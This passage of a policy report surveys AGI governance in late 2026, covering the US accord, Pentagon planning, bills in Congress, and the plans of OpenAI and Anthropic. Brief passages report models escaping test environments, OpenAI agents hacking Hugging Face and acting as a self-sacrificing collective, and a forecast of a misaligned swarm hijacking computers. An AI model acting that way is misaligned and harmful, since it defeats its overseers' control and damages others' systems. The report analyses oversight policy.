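1. A serious incident would start a conversation between the two governments, once the channel works. They have not defined an incident, and the arrival of AGI might not be one. China's own plans contain no trigger.
2. Each government would decide for itself. Xi wants humans to stay in control, and Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting rules out a handover of major military decisions to AI. Neither leader has said who should decide what an AGI is for.
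3. Neither government has agreed to slow down or to stop before superintelligence. The dialogue could discuss it as one of AI's "risks and benefits", but nothing obliges the two sides to raise it.
4. China offers poorer countries training, open-source software and help with infrastructure. The September agreement does not mention income or access, and the United States is restricting China's access to chips.
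5. The agreement covers two governments and puts no duties on their companies. It has no means of verification, though so far it contains little to verify beyond whether the two sides have met and whether the channel works.

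## The United States: a voluntary accord, a defence committee and bills in Congress

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and most of the companies that might build AGI, so its government could do more than any other to decide what happens after AGI is built. It has published no plan. The Trump administration wants to stay ahead of China and mostly leaves safety to the companies. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, and some of its members want to ban superintelligence.

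### The AI Action Plan

Three days after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan. The order (Federal Register, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The plan, *Winning the Race*, came out that July. Its three parts cover speeding up innovation, building data centres and power supplies, and selling American AI to allies while keeping advanced chips from rivals. None of them is about AGI or what should follow it.

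A few of the plan's recommendations would be useful anyway. It supports research on how to understand and control AI systems, and tests of the most capable models for national security risks. It also calls for the Department of Labor to prepare scenarios for different levels of job disruption. But it does not define winning or set out what the winner should do.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

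On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed a one-page agreement on AI safety. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. According to Hindustan Times, those who attended but did not sign included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and two executives from the software company Palantir. Any serious verification system would need Microsoft and Amazon, because they own many of the data centres that AI companies rent.

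The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
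3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Earlier incidents clearly prompted the clause about break-ins. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards, which they need to do because the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out. Until they agree, each company can choose who examines it and how.

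Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but no court can enforce it. The signatories accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the Indian news agency IANS, and promised to carry them out in any case.

Business Standard and IANS both describe each layer of the text, and neither reports a clause about AGI, AI systems designing their successors, or who should get the income. All four layers check whether a model works as its maker intends, so an AGI that obeyed its company perfectly would pass every check, whatever the company told it to do.

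The accord would have some effect if a company discovered that its model could replace its research staff. The company has to monitor its models' capabilities, so it would probably notice sooner, and its auditor and board committee might hear within days. But the committee's job is to see that problems get fixed, and in this case nothing would have gone wrong. Under the accord, nobody would have to tell the government or stop the model from starting work on its successor. The most valuable part for a later plan is the outside auditor, who could give a government or a rival independent evidence of what the company was doing, but only with permission to report to somebody other than the company.

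### A new name for AI

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their reports, websites and letters. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Existing laws and contracts keep the old term.

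Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal analysis, explains that the new name covers exactly what federal law already calls AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This includes spam filters. The government's name for every kind of AI is therefore almost identical to "superintelligence". The government says its new website America.gov, which answers questions about public services, runs on "Super Intelligence". A law against developing superintelligence would have to state clearly that it did not cover ordinary AI systems like this one.

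The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" that Congress could write into law. If the definition had separated ordinary AI from AGI, or AGI from superintelligence, a plan could have used it as a legal trigger. The deadline was 28 November. The government had not published a definition by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

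After a Fox News presenter kept saying "artificial", Trump posted on 28 November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. Neither the White House nor the commission immediately explained how, and a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

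### From a safety committee to the Super Intelligence Force

At the signing of the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. He did not name any members or explain how it would work, and there has been no public sign of it since. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" with four named members. The force may have replaced the committee, though he had also spoken in September of an AI force modelled on the Space Force, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

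Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force. He is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. All four work for the government, so the Force has no independent scientists, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff.

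The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The section on the government's role could include a plan for AGI. However, Trump's first instruction to the Force was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". A Justice Department task force that works with it will advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Force therefore seems unlikely to recommend strict new duties for companies.

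### The Pentagon's duty to plan

The closest thing to a legal duty to plan for AGI is section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. It began with Senator Mike Rounds's bill, *S. 2604* (2025), which would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The final law, enacted in December 2025, renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI among its duties.

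The deputy secretary of defence and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee, with the second-ranking officers of the armed services among its members. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. Four of the duties bear directly on AGI:

- The committee must write a policy for how the Pentagon will evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than any in existence, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".
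- It must forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, from AI agents to chips modelled on the brain.
- It must assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and develop ways to defend against its use.
- It must produce a strategy for overseeing advanced AI, including ways for people to override it.

The last of these duties concerns a possible handover of military decisions to AI. The law calls for guardrails that preserve "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". If AI systems come to react faster than officers can follow, a commander might argue that human decision making is no longer practical. The law also doesn't define AGI, so the committee will have to decide what the term covers.

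Even a perfect report from the committee would leave most of the period after AGI unplanned. The committee is responsible for the Pentagon's use of AI and for threats from abroad. It has not been instructed to consider who should control an AGI built by a private company, whether that company should go on to build superintelligence, or how the public should share in the proceeds.

The Pentagon was supposed to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public evidence by 30 June that it had done so or that the committee had met. None has emerged since. The committee may be working out of public view, since the law does not require the Pentagon to announce its creation. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing on the Pentagon's plans.

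The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, about a day before the Force's, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the committee will make much progress by then. It has no dedicated staff or budget, it has to meet only once every three months, and its very senior members may pass the work to subordinates. The law also ends the committee's mandate on 31 December 2027, around when some forecasters expect AGI.

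The Pentagon's leaders may also put speed ahead of caution. In a January 2026 memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth's deputy is one of the committee's two leaders.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would prohibit the development and use of superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until the government had safety rules, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. It would also create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls this agency a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill proposes stronger public control than any of the other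 main proposals.

The ban would set a clear rule where the accord has none. On the Monday in question, the company could not set its model to work on a superintelligent successor, and during the pause it might not be allowed to train a successor at all. One objection is that a Chinese company still could. Will Fithian, a statistician quoted by Common Dreams, would answer it by stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating a deal with China to make the halt international. Such a deal would require far more than the exchange of views the two governments have agreed to so far.

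A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would regulate developers without banning superintelligence. Its sponsors are Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also published a draft "Great American AI Act" in June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. These clauses would fill much of the gap that Sarma and colleagues found in the public evidence on automated research. Depending on the wording, they could also require the company to report what it had discovered on Monday, which makes them the most useful trigger in any American proposal.

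Anthropic wrote its own bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October while the company was circulating it in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A model that could replace a research staff would be unlikely to meet that test, at least at first. The draft would also have overridden some state laws and let outside evaluators work without a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November, Amodei set out principles for a stricter law.

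None of these proposals has become law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress would be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm sees support in both parties for mandatory safety rules. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a group to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response.

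Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count, so they would need about thirty Republicans in the House and eleven in the Senate. Getting that many to vote for a ban on superintelligence looks out of reach. Compulsory audits have a better chance, because Trump has already signed an accord that allows for them to become law.

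### The argument over a light touch

The administration credits America's lead in AI to its own restraint. Trump wrote in a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". His officials prefer to work with the companies directly. In August they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, but the result is not public, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Trump has also argued that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. Flexibility has a practical advantage too, since a technical standard written into law can soon be out of date.

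Clayton has made the most substantial argument for speed. He told the Wall Street Journal that being second would increase the risks from America's adversaries, including risks that nobody has identified yet, while being first "will better enable us to address those risks". This argument is reasonable if the main danger is what China would do with AGI, but much weaker if the danger comes from the AI itself, because a country that hurries to be first has less time to make its systems safe. It also depends on the winner knowing what to do with its lead, and the administration has not published any plan for that. Law enforcement would not be much help just after AGI is built either, because letting an AI system design a better one is not a crime.

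Critics object to leaving such decisions to companies. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, compares AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where governments do not let manufacturers certify themselves. He wants compulsory review of the most powerful models before release. In May, newspapers reported that the White House might set up a group to oversee such reviews. Aguirre welcomed this as a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Four months later, Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

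Some people inside the companies also have doubts. In November, less than two months after Meta signed the accord, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that society should not accept a handover to AI, and that a good future probably requires "the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions" from its current ones. Fithian complained that Wang did not commit Meta to slowing down or ask the government to step in. A single company that slowed down would mainly fall behind the others, so Wang's warning is a better argument for a law than for another voluntary promise.

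### The American answers to the five questions

1. No event starts a federal plan. The new name for AI applies to spam filters and superintelligence alike, so it cannot serve as a threshold. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would at least make companies disclose recursive self-improvement.
2. The boards of AI companies would decide, with the president free to put pressure on them. The Pentagon committee is supposed to work out how people can keep control of military AI, but has shown no public sign of work.
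3. The administration wants the United States to win, and has set no point at which to stop. The Sanders and Casar bill would stop short of superintelligence.
4. The accord leaves income and access to the companies. Trump has asked the Force to "improve the lives, of all Americans", but he has not explained how they would share in the gains.
5. The accord binds six signatories morally, and auditors of their own choosing check the companies' controls. Section 1535 is legally binding, but it binds only the Pentagon, and what it requires is a committee and a report.

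## OpenAI: what it has promised to do when AGI arrives

OpenAI has made promises about AGI since 2018. The boldest was to stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI has never publicly withdrawn this promise, but it has stopped repeating it. Its 2026 papers are mainly about how governments should share the gains from AI, though in November it also proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become.

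### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

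Because this trigger depends on a forecast, it has the advantage of taking effect before AGI exists. But the Charter doesn't say who decides whether the condition has been met. By default, OpenAI's own leaders would judge whether a rival was careful enough and how likely it was to succeed, without seeing most of its research. They would have to stop competing if they put the rival's chances at 60% but could carry on if they put them at 45%, and no outsider could prove them wrong.

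Late 2026 looks a lot like the situation the Charter describes. AGI may be close, and one of the leading developers is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and made safety their selling point. OpenAI has not stopped competing with it. OpenAI could answer that it is ahead, and that the promise applies only if another project gets close to AGI first. If Brockman is right that OpenAI reached AGI in September, no other project can get there first, so the promise no longer applies.

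### The principles of April 2026

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), sets out five principles for the company: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He expects "periods" when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Unlike the Charter's promise to stop and help a rival, which he does not mention, this allows for a pause and involves governments. However, he does not say what would trigger such a period, and OpenAI would return to its own work afterwards.

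The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, but in its policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as its guide. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. It is more accurate to say that OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise but has stopped relying on it, so a rival would be unwise to count on its help. Altman had promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but his post does not explain what became of the old commitment.

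There is a decent argument for dropping the promise to step aside for the leading project. Euronews reports that Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that he thinks the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. If OpenAI stepped aside, it would be helping one project gain that power.

### AGI as a term in a contract

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and its total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. In return, it got a capped share of future profits and a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft would have no right to the systems that came after. The exclusion was meant to keep an investor from owning the most valuable technology.

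The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. In 2023 the two companies privately agreed that OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the technology news site The Information reported the following year. Because this test measured profit, a very popular chatbot might have passed it, while a system whose great discoveries were given away would have failed.

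In October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The panel's verdict mattered for some of Microsoft's rights and not for others:

- OpenAI would go on sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
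- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 in any case, including models built after AGI.

The announcement did not name the experts or give them a definition to apply.

The companies revised the contract again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how far the technology advances, so they did not depend on whether Brockman's announcement in September was right. Microsoft's licence to the models still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

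OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is a rare case of AGI as a legal trigger, and it is not encouraging. Even with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, the two companies tried using a board's judgement, a profit figure and an expert panel to determine when AGI had arrived, then eventually chose dates instead. A public plan could still use an expert panel if the panel had a definition of AGI and the right to see the evidence. The contract only divided money and technology between the two companies, and never required OpenAI to tell a government about AGI or to stop and think before building something smarter.

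### The 2023 papers and what followed

OpenAI's most ambitious ideas about coordination date from 2023. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for public standards for when to stop a training run and independent audits before new systems are released. It also suggested that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast they increased their compute, and slow down together at "critical junctures".

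*Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), signed by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, describes two ways to coordinate development. Governments could set up a joint project that existing developers would join, or developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. An inspectorate like the IAEA would oversee every project above some threshold of capability or resources. Companies could start by voluntarily doing some of what the inspectorate might later require. The three signatories opposed trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because they thought this would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

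No such agency or cap exists, and OpenAI has since dismantled some of its own safeguards. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited a limit on investors' returns, meant to remove the temptation to chase unlimited profit with a dangerous system, and the nonprofit's power to override the business and even cancel shareholders' equity. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the limit on returns and became a more conventional company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the stock. The Conversation notes that the company must consider interests other than its shareholders', but that its board decides how much weight to give them.

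OpenAI also closed two teams that worked on preparing for advanced AI. It set up the "Superalignment" team in July 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was closed in May 2024, when both of its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were, closed that October. Its head, Miles Brundage, who is thanked in the superintelligence paper, wrote when he resigned that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams, so some of the work may have continued.

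### Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper with twenty ideas for governments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces it, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to develop them. More than 400 responses had arrived by June. Some of the ideas are much closer to being policies than others:

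- **A public wealth fund** would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, the fund would invest in AI firms and in businesses that adopt the technology, and citizens would receive the returns, according to The Next Web (2026). This is a mechanism, although its effect depends on how much the companies put in.
- **New taxes** would replace revenue that governments lose as wages shrink. The Decoder lists higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, and OpenAI also raises the possibility of taxing automated labour. Governments already know how to tax capital gains. To tax automated labour, they would first have to decide how much of a firm's work a machine had done.
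- **A shorter working week** would start with trials. NDTV quotes the proposal, under which employers and unions would try a 32-hour week at full pay while keeping output constant. If it worked, they would make the shorter week permanent or turn the saved hours into paid leave. This is the most concrete idea of the five. For someone who now works 40 hours, it requires 25% more output per hour.
- **A right to AI** would treat access as essential, like literacy or electricity. This is mainly an aim. It leaves open how good the AI must be, and a company could sell everyone a cheap chatbot while keeping its best model for its own research.
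- **Containment playbooks** would help authorities "contain dangerous AI systems once they have been released into the world", in the words that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes. This is also an aim, since somebody would still have to write the playbooks. They would need to cover the case where copies of a model are already on computers that its developer doesn't control.

The paper's best trigger is in one of its less prominent ideas. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the company's own summary, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds. Employment and wage statistics could trigger the expansion without anyone having to declare AGI. But the scheme would help people only after they had started losing work, and by then the decision on whether to build superintelligence might be long past.

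### What a wealth fund would pay each person

The fund has gone further politically than the other ideas. Altman pitched it to the Trump administration in 2025, and Trump confirmed in June 2026 that the two sides were talking, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. OpenAI suggested that leading American AI companies each contribute 5% of their shares, with Alaska's oil fund as a model. Ziady (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that OpenAI's own 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion and that a deal might need an act of Congress. Senator Sanders wants companies to hand over half of their stock, which about seven in ten Americans favoured in a June survey (Schena, 2026).

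Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value 5% stakes in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion in total. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, which should leave it enough to keep growing, and 340 million people shared the income equally, each person would receive about $94 a year.

| What the fund owns | Value | Yearly payment per person |
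|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $5 |
| 5% of the six companies | $800 billion | $94 |
| Half of the six companies | $8 trillion | $941 |
| Enough to pay everyone $1,000 a month | $102 trillion | $12,000 |

The government could pay more by using up the fund over ten years. Hill and Menke calculate that if it sold a tenth of the $800 billion in shares each year, while prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion in total, or about $410 per person per year.

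American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, or about $35,000 for every person in the country. The fund would pay far less, although it would grow just when people needed it. If AGI made the six companies ten times as valuable, the 5% stake would pay each person $941 a year instead of $94. Even this would replace less than 3% of wages, so a fund on OpenAI's scale could only supplement taxes and ordinary welfare. Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, also includes a citizen's dividend.

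### The case against the fund, and against OpenAI

Hill and Menke support a wealth fund but want it to be permanent and consider 5% far too little. Norway's fund is worth $2.2 trillion, or nearly $400,000 per Norwegian, while $800 billion comes to about $2,350 per American.

The CEPR, a left-leaning economic think tank, objects that a fund would put public money into AI shares, propping up a bubble and helping billionaires cash out. This is a good argument against a fund that buys AI shares, but a weaker one against a fund that receives them as gifts and then diversifies. Politicians might also interfere with how a fund invests. The Hoover Institution points to Canada, where a public fund's independent board sets investment policy, but notes that even Norway's fund faces political fights over which companies to exclude.

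Prospect suggests that the fund may be a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". Even if it isn't a bribe, the fund would create a conflict of interest. A government that owned 5% of every leading AI company would lose money whenever it ordered one of them to stop training. Voters who received a yearly cheque from the same shares might object to the order too.

Companies could instead share their wealth without involving the government. In October 2026 Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company, subject to stockholders' approval. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has decided who will choose the beneficiaries. Under Anthropic's arrangement the state would have no stake in AI's growth, but the public would also have no right to the money.

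Other critics doubt OpenAI's sincerity. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the industrial policy paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that changes this large will not happen unless somebody fights for them, and that the industry should spend its lobbying money on that fight. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, recalled hearing most of the ideas in 2023 and thought the paper lacked the means to carry them out. But Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, a frequent opponent of OpenAI, thought the paper was a real improvement and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting.

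Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* contrasts the 2026 paper with OpenAI's lobbying in 2024 against SB 1047, a Californian bill that included audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster, all of which resemble proposals in the paper. The article acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a single state regulating the industry. Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* reports that OpenAI has since supported several state safety measures. In November its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for enforceable standards and ways to shut down dangerous systems. OpenAI's record is mixed, and its behaviour when Congress next votes on compulsory audits will be better evidence of what it supports than another paper.

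Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* defends the basic idea of the fund. If machines create most of the wealth, most of the income will go to whoever owns them, so spreading ownership addresses the cause of the inequality. The argument is persuasive, but owning a few shares would not give citizens any say over what the machines do.

### A limit on superintelligence

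On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

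OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve. But language models already predict text better than people do, so perplexity alone cannot show how much smarter than people a model is. It also doesn't measure the model's aims. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

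OpenAI has taken two steps without waiting for other developers. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and it has decided to publish its progress on perplexity. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman also backed Amodei's call to "pace the frontier". However, OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The Charter's promise would have been one way out of this problem, because it did not depend on what rivals did.

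### OpenAI's answers to the five questions

1. The Charter's trigger is a rival with a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, but OpenAI seems to have stopped relying on it. The November proposal would use capability thresholds, which developers have yet to agree on.
2. OpenAI's board would decide, within the law. Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key questions, and he and Brockman reject a gradual handover to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Yet in the company's governance proposal of June 2026, the outside evaluator could not block a model's release, as Khan points out.
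3. Development would go on to superintelligence, within limits that rise over time. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on any system that it cannot make safe enough.
4. Citizens would receive income from a public wealth fund and affordable access to AI. Both proposals are for the United States, and OpenAI has not explained what people elsewhere would get.
5. OpenAI's principles bind only OpenAI, which can change them. Publishing perplexity figures would let outsiders follow its progress, but they would have to trust the company to measure its best model.

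## Anthropic and its rivals: slowing development and keeping decisions with people

Anthropic wants Congress to slow AI development by law. Its proposal is more detailed and sets more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, began 2026 convinced that a slowdown could not work and arrived at the proposal over four essays that year. He has written much less about how people would stay in charge of AI more capable than they are. In November the leading companies argued publicly about whether people should stay in charge.

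### From disclosure to binding rules

*The Adolescence of Technology*, the first of the essays, came out in January and is mostly about what could go wrong. One section is about tyrants who use AI to gain or keep power, and Amodei counts AI companies among those who might try. At the time he thought stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because other companies and authoritarian countries would keep developing it.

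Anthropic made a similar argument in February, when it removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. It said less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*.

Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June, Amodei (2026) thought these laws were no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the slowness of governments to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and proposed regulating AI models like airliners. Developers would have to submit their models to tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. The tests would cover cyberattacks,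 biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The comparison with aviation has a weakness, because a check before release would come too late for some of what an AI model can do. An airliner carries no passengers until it leaves the factory, but a model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company uses it. It can also attack other people's computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face that summer.

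### The employees' letter

At the end of July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 signatures when the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that the number later passed 1,300. Amodei signed it, according to The Straits Times.

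The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" for a slowdown, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. On the same day, Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

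Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with them. They see substantial uncertainty but still want the government to prepare, starting with measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. This seems right, since ways of checking what a data centre is doing would be useful for almost any agreement about AI and have to be developed in advance.

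### Three steps in September

Over the summer Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had started to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

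He also explained what he would do with the extra time. Campaigners had called for a pause in 2023, but he thinks the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compares studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so there is far more to learn from them. He believes that even a year or two of extra work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

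1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company would let a team of outside experts work inside it, with access like an employee's. They would check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff in the same way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
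3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, China above all, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

A company can take only the first of the three steps alone, but the other two depend on that step. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to limit their training, each would want someone in the other's offices who could tell whether the other company had kept to the agreement.

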